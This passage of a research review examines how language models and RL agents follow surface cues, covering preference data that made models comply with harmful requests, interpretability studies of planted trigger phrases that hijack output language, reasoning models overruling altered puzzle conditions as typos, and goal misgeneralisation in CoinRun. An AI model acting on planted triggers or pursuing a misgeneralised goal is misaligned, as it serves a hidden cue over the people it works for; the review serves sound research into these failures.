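OLMo 2's preference data contain 378,341 pairs of responses, which an automated process generated and graded. In some pairs, the response marked as better complies with a harmful request and the other refuses. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the unwanted change in behaviour, altered the top 30,000 and repeated the DPO training. Removing these pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the better and worse responses reduced them by 78%. This is strong evidence that the pairs contributed to the failure. It is less clear why a formatting instruction became the cue. Grading errors also contributed here, unlike in most of Tülu 3's cases.

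Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) report a similar side effect from another preference dataset in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used open collection, made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. They cite Murray and colleagues' work as an example of models learning an exaggerated style from their data.

### The effect of added context

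Most of the tests in *Chunky Post-Training* send a model a single prompt with nothing before it. Murray and colleagues found that the cues had a weaker effect when other exchanges came before the invention questions. Examples of correctly answered questions about true inventions reduced the false denials, but so did examples on unrelated subjects and examples in which the assistant rejected an invention. Ten of those rejections reduced the false denials more than a single example of a correct answer did.

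Their explanation is that Tülu 3 learned the format only at the start of a conversation. An invention question that follows other exchanges looks less like the training examples, so the cue is weaker. The absence of earlier text may have become part of the cue.

Chat services normally place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, before the user's first message. The researchers repeated their searches using the published system prompts that Anthropic uses for Claude. They found fewer failures, and those were harder to reproduce. The improvement could come from the prompts' detailed instructions on how Claude should behave, from the additional text alone, or from both. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps would probably see fewer of these failures than the table suggests, while software that calls the model without a system prompt has less protection.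 The study did not test how the cues affect longer conversations, where an early mistake could influence later responses.

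## When does a model settle on a task or topic while processing a prompt?

One explanation of shortcuts is that a surface cue determines the task early and the rest of the processing follows from it. "Early" can mean in an early layer, since a language model passes every token through a stack of layers, or at an early token, since the model processes the prompt and writes its response from left to right. The same cue can take effect at a late token but in an early layer, or the reverse.

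### Layers, tokens and two kinds of evidence

A model has a set of activations for each token, and every layer updates them. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activations separately. Information moves only from left to right, so in "translate this contract into French", the activations at "contract" cannot reflect the word "French". After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

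Researchers mainly use probes and activation patching to look for the task in these activations. Probes can show that the activations contain information about the task, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests for a causal effect. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. If activations from a translation prompt make the model translate when the second prompt asks for a summary, those activations influence the choice of task.

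### Where in the prompt the task is represented

Work from 2023 and 2024 showed that a few activations can specify a task. Hendel and colleagues gave models several worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token before the answer. When they inserted this "task vector" into a prompt without examples, the model still performed the task. Todd and colleagues built similar "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads.

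*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares where a probe can identify a task with where patching can transfer it. The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, using prompts that listed worked examples marked "Q:" and "A:". After at least one complete example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens. But in most tasks, the model performed the task on a prompt without examples only when they patched in activations from the colon directly before the answer. Patching from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect.

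The probe's accuracy stayed high for tasks that shared a vocabulary, but some of its success may still come from vocabulary, since French words indicate a translation task. A successful probe in the middle of a prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has settled on a task. The failed transfers don't prove that it hasn't. The colon is the same in every task, so the information must reach it from earlier tokens, and patching one token at one layer can miss a representation spread over several. In two counting tasks, even patching the colon recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples.

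When a prompt required several different subtasks in a row, the activations at the colon supported only the first. Representations of the later subtasks formed at the commas before their answers. A model may therefore settle on each subtask separately, shortly before answering it.

The form of the request also matters. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared worked examples with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". To find the attention heads that matter for a task, they started from an uninformative prompt, for instance one with shuffled answers. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on informative prompts. The head's score was the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

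score = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

The 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The larger model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average. The overlap is well above chance, but most of the heads differ.

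Adding function vectors built from the instruction heads raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so these heads have a causal effect. Using both kinds of vector together usually worked better than using one. But for some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so the two kinds may not carry different information. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

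### One task, several circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually find one by averaging over many examples, which assumes that the model processes all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption using a standard score for how well a circuit *C* reproduces the full model *G*:

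*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the log-odds margin of the right answer over a particular wrong one, and ∅ is a baseline without the circuit. If the margin is 6 for the full model, 5 for the circuit and 1 for the baseline, the score is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8.

The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks what a particular box contains. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants of the same task. Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither, so 100 of the 272 transfers failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

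These results don't show that every rewording produces a new circuit. The variants also changed the complexity of the prompt or the kind of names in it, and 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task. All nine pairs from a task about completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. Any shortfall larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure. The circuits differed less than one might expect from the transfer results. Pairs that failed in both directions shared a median of 45% of the connections found in either circuit, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions.

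Rai and colleagues also found a single circuit for a mixture of arithmetic and box questions. It scored 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit can therefore score well even when it combines two mechanisms. If a model followed the verb in some translation requests and the topic in others, one circuit might reproduce both behaviours, and its score would not distinguish them.

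### Following a cue through the layers

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as the cue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor appeared only in negative reviews and another only in positive ones. The names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting the name of the actor from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

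Patching showed that the first-layer MLP adds information to the name, and that a few attention heads in the last layers carry it to the final token, where it changes the predicted label. Restoring only this path reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy loss across both kinds of review from 30 to 6 percentage points.

Eshuijs and colleagues call the model's decision premature, because the heads copy label information from the name before the model has taken the whole review into account. The activations at the name cannot reflect any text after it. The name appears early in the text but changes the prediction only in the last layers.

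Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, traced a cue that no researcher had planted. Drug names have standardised endings, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. The ending is useful, but it does not reveal everything about a drug, or whether the drug exists. Models often treated invented names such as "dimicillin" as real medicines. To measure how much a model's recognition of a real drug depends on the ending, Mo and colleagues calculated

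ending score = (*p*<sub>ending</sub> − *p*<sub>neither</sub>) / (*p*<sub>full</sub> − *p*<sub>neither</sub>)

Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the drug's definition when the name is complete, when only its ending is kept, or when both parts are replaced by invented ones. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the ending score is 0.75. How much Qwen2.5-7B relied on each cue depended on what the prompt asked. In multiple-choice questions, it relied mainly on the ending for 206 of 653 drugs and on the combination of both parts for 157. When asked whether a drug treats a condition, it relied mainly on the ending for 110 drugs and on the combination for 187.

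The team then patched activations from names with a real ending into prompts with a completely invented name. In both models tested, the patches had strong effects at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2–10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. The ending seems to shape the model's representation of the drug early, and later layers seem to use that representation to produce the answer. For drugs the model recognised by their full name, the ending alone reproduced less of the effect.

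Mo and colleagues support this account with Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for directions in the activations that control a behaviour. This part of the evidence is weaker because the method can appear to find a feature the model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when the method combines one direction that detects something in the input with another that changes the output.

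The cue most similar to a choice of task is a planted phrase that changes the output language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a certain three-word Latin phrase. By patching between the real phrase and similar fake ones, they found that the model distinguishes the real phrase 7.5–25% of the way through its layers. The switch then uses some of the components the model ordinarily uses for language. Of the ten attention heads most important for the phrase, three to six were also among the ten most important for continuing ordinary text in that language.

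In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30, near the end of the network. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so the heads' role is better established for German.

A signal near the output can also result from the choice rather than cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a feature in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model that was active in 95% of cases where a planted phrase had selected French. Strengthening such features produced the target language in at most 3% of outputs.

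### Critical windows in the response

The model may not have settled on a task when it begins to write. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) study critical windows, short stretches of generation in which some feature of the output becomes fixed. They find these windows by cutting off the end of a finished response and having the model complete it again many times. If a story about a cat loses only its last line, the new ending will probably still be about a cat, but if the cut also removes the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog.

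Suppose a model receives the request "translate this contract", and the topic makes a summary four times as likely as a translation. Each token of the response changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(token | translation) / P(token | summary)

The table follows one possible response, with invented probabilities.

| Token | P(token \| translation) | P(token \| summary) | Odds of translation to summary | Probability of translation |
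|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Here | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| the | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| translated | 0.5 | 0.005 | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| contract | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If a researcher cuts the response just before "translated" and has the model write the rest again, about 33% of the new versions will be translations. If the cut comes just after that word, 98% will be, so the critical window is a single token. Had the model written "summary" there instead, with the two probabilities reversed, the odds of a translation would have become 1 to 200. The topic made a summary more likely, but the random choice of the fourth token settled the task. If the odds of a translation had started at 1 to 10,000, the prompt would have practically settled the task, and the response would probably contain no such window.

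The theorem in *Blink of an eye* makes this precise for any division of a model's possible responses into groups. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap. Let group A contain the translations, and let a larger group B contain both the translations and the summaries. All other responses, such as refusals, lie outside B. Suppose that after a cut of a certain length:

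- the shortened texts from A and B are at most ε apart;
- the shortened texts from B are at least 1 − ε² away from those outside it.

If the model then completes the shortened translations again, the results differ from the distribution of B by at most

ε(1 + max(1, *W*)/√2)

where *W* is the total probability of responses outside B divided by that of B. The cut has removed the difference between translating and summarising, but not the difference between either of these and refusing. With ε = 0.05 and *W* no larger than 1, the new completions are within about 0.085 of the original mixture of translations and summaries.

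The theorem concerns the distribution of texts, so it cannot identify the activations that fix a feature, and it doesn't guarantee a short window. Li, Karan and Chen calculate the window's length for particular models of text. In one of these models, solving a mathematics problem is a random walk in which each step moves towards a right or a wrong answer. A strong solver steps towards the right answer with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's length is proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the whole solution.

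In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B filled blanks in five sentences with options such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where each choice first appeared, as the theory predicts. This test is easy to pass, because the response has to name each option at a known place. Another experiment covered three models and seven reasoning benchmarks. A window was counted wherever the probability of repeating the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between consecutive cuts in the response. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 17–42% of responses had a window, depending on the model.

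In the other responses, the answer may have been predictable from the start or become fixed gradually. Responses with a window were 36–46 percentage points less accurate on MATH than those without one, but the windows may not cause the mistakes, since hard problems could produce both. Whether a model refuses a request also depends heavily on the first few tokens of its response.

### Answers that settle before they appear

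A model's answer can become predictable before it appears in the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines before its verdict. At every token, they calculated how likely each verdict would be if it came next:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

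The model counted as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (88% confidence) and never afterwards favoured the other answer. On average, this happened 17–31 tokens before the verdict became visible.

In the basic even-or-odd task, the model committed to an answer around token 26 and gave its verdict around token 43, so it may have used the first lines to do the sum. When it had to compare two sums, it committed after only about five tokens and gave its verdict around token 37. It was right 84% of the time, but it also committed early to wrong answers. Changing the activations shifted δ but did not reliably change the answer, so the measure shows when the answer becomes predictable but not what determines it.

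In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) looked for an early preference produced by a misleading cue. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Applied just before Qwen3-8B gave its answer, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and five of six that recommended driving, compared with 17% of the time for unrelated text. The early preference evidently did not determine the answer in those five driving responses.

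The sample is small and covers only one question, and the oracle is sensitive to how its prompt is worded. When Jo gave it activations from the stated answer itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the prompt named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the prompt was open-ended. Jo also cites stronger evidence from Cox and colleagues (2026), who predicted models' final answers from activations recorded before any reasoning. They reversed the answer in more than half of the cases by changing those activations, which is causal evidence that an early preference can affect the final answer.

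Once a model has written an answer, that answer becomes a cue for what follows. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, changing a single answer token affected the answer to a related question. For example, a model's answer about whether chess is a sport could affect its answer about whether chess is mainly a hobby.

### Does later processing merely follow the cue?

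The patching experiments support the first half of the explanation for drug endings and the planted Latin phrase, which affect a model's output through representations that form in early layers. The second half, that later processing merely follows, is much less convincing. In GPT-2, disabling a few late heads removed most of the effect of the actors' names, so the early layers alone had not settled the label. The relative strength of competing features also changes from layer to layer, as the contests among 37 features showed.

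Other patching results suggest that a model usually settles on a word's meaning gradually. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes patching words with two unrelated meanings from one context into another. In Llama, about 30% of the ten most likely next tokens matched the new context after a patch in the early layers, compared with about 75% in the middle layers and 95% in the late ones. Some increase is unavoidable, because a late patch leaves fewer layers that could undo the change. But the weak effect of early patches suggests that the early layers had not yet fixed the meaning.

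Later layers can work against information that was available earlier. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes recovered the right count from the early and middle layers, though this does not prove that the models had worked it out in a form they could use. The models' answers were hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. Patching showed that MLPs in the last two layers, and sometimes attention heads in the last one, reduced the probability of the right answer.

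The evidence for early commitment is weaker still when a model must choose between tasks. Li, Campbell and colleagues could identify the task throughout the prompt only with probes, and the representation they could transfer appeared just before the answer. The shortcut experiments traced cues for a film rating, a drug class and an output language, but did not test prompts where the topic suggested one task and an explicit instruction requested another. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model only on translating recipes and summarising contracts, then ask it to "translate this contract". Patching the verb and the topic separately at each layer would show at which layers each one influences the choice of task.

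## Can step-by-step reasoning correct a wrong first reading?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to reread the prompt and correct a wrong first reading. To test whether they do, researchers alter famous problems so that the wording still resembles the original but the answer changes. In one well-known puzzle, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle, and each walks along an edge in a randomly chosen direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle so that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". All three now go the same way, so the expected answer is 0, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4.

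One of these models noticed the change but treated it as a mistake, explaining that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The other two worked through the old solution without mentioning the change. It would be better if a model started on the old solution, then noticed the new condition and corrected itself. Researchers have to examine the reasoning as well as the final answer to tell whether a model missed the change or rejected it.

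### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the plain version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people answered six questions each.

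| | Genuine riddles | Plain versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The models looked for a nonexistent trick in 90.8% of their errors on the plain versions. Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake when it answered a distressed parent's message as if it were a riddle. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally.

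The comparison on genuine riddles favours the models, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. Given the first 40% of each riddle, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to answer the plain version correctly. But Gemini had memorized as many riddles as Claude and still did well on the plain versions, so a model that has memorized a riddle does not always repeat its answer.

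Expecting a trick is reasonable if nearly all riddle-like questions in the training data have one, as Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge. But they object that the models did not check whether the question they were given needed a trick.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning. The researchers prompted the models for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, and they report that no model used a reasoning mode. But they switched this mode off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings, so a model that reasons by default may still have done so.

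### Do reasoning models do better?

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail on altered puzzles because of the wording by adding a third version of each puzzle. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon on the island maroon. The third version keeps this logic but replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams. The table shows accuracy on 64 sets of these three versions for four of the nine models tested, all now outdated. GPT-4o is an ordinary model, and the other three are reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning before answering.

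| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better when the altered puzzle no longer resembled the famous one, so they could solve some of the problems they failed when the wording was familiar. In a larger set of 97 altered puzzles, 22 of o1's answers were wrong and nearly identical to the old solution. Traces of the old solution could also appear in correct answers. For the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the old impossibility proof instead of noticing that the two equal groups could pair up.

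The reasoning models generally did better on altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the same with 149 variants of 25 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%, although the 11 models in the study were almost perfect on the original puzzles. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. The advantage was less consistent for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4, tested as the reasoning model, solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

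The researchers also examined the reasoning of five small open models step by step. About half the steps were logically sound, and 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion. When a step started from a faulty premise, the most common problems were:

- too little evidence for the conclusion (24–27%);
- an assumption that the puzzle did not support (21–23%);
- a distorted version of the puzzle's facts (18–22%);
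- an error carried over from an earlier step (17–20%).

The proportions are too similar to identify one main cause, and the automated classifier agreed with human judgements only 71% of the time.

Small changes to a problem can greatly affect a model's accuracy even when the problem isn't famous. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models a simple question: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing only the two numbers moved GPT-4's accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Models that failed could still answer related questions, such as how many girls there are in total, so the arithmetic and the family terms did not cause the failures.

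Reasoning models again did better than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied with the numbers in the question. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3% on that version, although it scored 94% on the competition problems in MATH-500. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Some of them may have seen the original question in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after that question became public, was almost perfect on it but did much worse on a similar version that the researchers had not yet published.

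### When the question is unclear

Some apparent failures may come from unclear questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) varied the names and numbers in grade-school math problems, and also added clauses that were meant to be irrelevant. The added clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, which many readers took as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

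*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems with varied names and numbers. Accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those problems, the clauses lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

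In one rejected clause, a review found that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points instead of three. If the question asks for Qasim's total, a careful reader might subtract three points, but the answer key doesn't account for the clause, so this counts as an error. By contrast, a clause about three unpaid days that Luis took off in February can't affect a question about a later month's total. The models handled clauses like this well.

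This is strong evidence that unclear clauses caused much of the original drop. Progress since 2024 cannot be the main explanation, because GPT-4o also showed no significant drop on the 117 problems. But the check may have removed some irrelevant but especially tempting clauses, making the remaining test easier. A second model accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops were still not significant on the clauses it accepted. A sample of 117 problems is large enough to show a drop of 30 points but too small to rule out a drop of a few points.

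The same criticism applies to some altered puzzles. "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" is so odd that a person might also take it for a mistake. Another of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles asks a condemned man to choose between a burning room, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the original, the lions are dead because they have not eaten for three years. The altered version has no obviously safe room. One model still chose the lions because they would be dead or extremely weak after three days, which is false whichever room is safest. Fascendini and colleagues avoided the problem in their version by making one room empty. They also accepted alternative answers that made sense, and the models still did much worse on the plain versions.

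### Noticing a change and overruling it

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate changes to a puzzle that a model misses from those it notices but overrides. One example alters a famous puzzle in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. In another example, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated the statement as a typo.

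The researchers had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether they reflected the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy among the responses that did:

accuracy after noticing = responses that notice the change and are right / all responses that notice the change

A low value means the model often takes in the condition but still answers incorrectly. Some models in the study can answer with or without reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison than one between different models. The table shows approximate outcomes for Qwen3-32B on 80 altered puzzles, calculated from the published rates.

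| Outcome | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the change, right answer | 63% | 37% |
| Notices the change, wrong answer | 22% | 59% |
| No sign of noticing | 16% | 4% |

With reasoning, the model noticed the change more often but gave far fewer right answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall accuracy also fell with reasoning, from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at 66%. Reasoning can therefore make a wrong reading worse, though not in every model.

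The measure doesn't show whether a model read the condition correctly from the start or corrected itself later. It also groups responses that treat the condition as a typing error with those that accept it and then make some other mistake, and distinguishing them requires reading the reasoning. If part of the reasoning is hidden, a judge can miss that the model noticed a change. OpenAI does not release its models' full reasoning, which may be why o4-mini showed signs of noticing in only 40% of its responses to the puzzles.

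Cutting the reasoning short gives more direct evidence of what additional reasoning does. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and made it answer once it reached a token limit.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No imposed limit | 30% | 73% |

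On the altered problems, further reasoning apparently spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, but it was essential on the original problems. A short limit on reasoning is therefore not a general remedy, because a developer would have to know in advance which problems are altered.

The researchers also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and the altered problem. When the final answer was wrong, the reasoning became more similar to the original solution as it went on. *TuringSpace* (2026) reports a related pattern in visual puzzles, where open reasoning models formed a wrong belief in the first few steps. More than four-fifths of the reasoning then built on that belief, and the models often invented evidence for it instead of checking the screenshot.

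Treating an odd condition as a typing error is sometimes reasonable, since people make mistakes when they copy famous problems. Jang and colleagues therefore tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions. On the altered AIME problems, these hints raised accuracy from 30% to between 36% and 43%, still far below the 73% on the originals. The model's doubts about the question therefore probably explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

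### Can a prompt direct the reasoning?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a more detailed prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. The prompt also banned memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy on the altered puzzles rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points for five open models. The best of them, a Qwen model, improved from 49.7% to 56.4%, but still failed on more than 40% of the puzzles.

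A prompt had a much larger effect on whether a model recommended walking or driving to a nearby car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 attempts with the question alone. It recommended driving in 85% of attempts when a prompt made it describe the situation and the task before deciding, but in only 30% when the prompt instead gave details about the user's car and where it was parked. Stating the goal seems to have helped the model account for the need to bring the car.

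Step-by-step reasoning may not correct a wrong first reading when the prompt contains many other instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when given reasoning instructions alone, but in only 0–30% of attempts when the same instructions were part of a longer system prompt.

The goal can influence a model's answer without determining it. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven open models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and switched to driving only once the distance reached a threshold, which ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at 100 metres. The requirement to bring the car made driving more likely at every distance, but the distance cue was stronger at short range. An answer can also acknowledge that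 a question is tricky and still be wrong. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a model called the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommended walking.

### How well do current models do?

Newer models do much better than earlier ones on trick questions in general. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, which Epoch AI says test common sense through trick questions and situations involving space, time or social cues. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4%. According to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, slightly above the human average of 83.7%. That average comes from only nine people, so the models' small lead over humans is uncertain.

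SimpleBench measures a slightly different ability from altered riddles, because most of its questions do not depend on resembling a famous problem. The newest scores on altered riddles, from Fascendini and colleagues in June 2026, are for older models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Current models may do considerably better, especially when they reason, but we cannot tell from SimpleBench scores alone how often they still give the familiar answer to an altered question.

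## Can reinforcement learning turn a wrong cue into a wrong goal?

A wrong cue can affect a long series of actions as well as a single answer. In reinforcement learning, a system may learn to pursue something that always accompanied the rewarded outcome in training, instead of the outcome itself. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

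### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from a simple video game and predates today's language-model agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the network still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

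The network trained on a wide variety of levels generated by a program, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere.

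Other games needed more variety. In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, but the network kept using the corner as a cue until the area was quite large.

The coin had some influence even on the network trained with it always at the end. That network missed the coin less often than a player would if it could not see the coin and ran into it only by accident.

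### When is it a goal?

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which the system appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation differs from a capability failure, in which the system just gets stuck in new levels. It also differs from a badly chosen reward, where the system behaves in an unwanted way and still scores highly. The CoinRun network scored poorly on a reward that correctly described what the researchers wanted.

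To make the definition formal, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The first, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), is the probability of the trajectory averaged over systems that pursue some reward. The second, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), is its probability averaged over systems without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

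*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ)

In a small grid world, one system went to the goal's old location, and the explanation that it had a goal was millions of times more probable than the explanation that it had none. The explanation without a goal was more probable for a system that had memorised a route and got lost elsewhere. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward.

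It can also be hard to tell which goal a system has learned. To test whether the CoinRun network was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made that wall permeable. In all 114 attempts that reached it, the character passed through and kept going right. But the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part of the system that chooses actions, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

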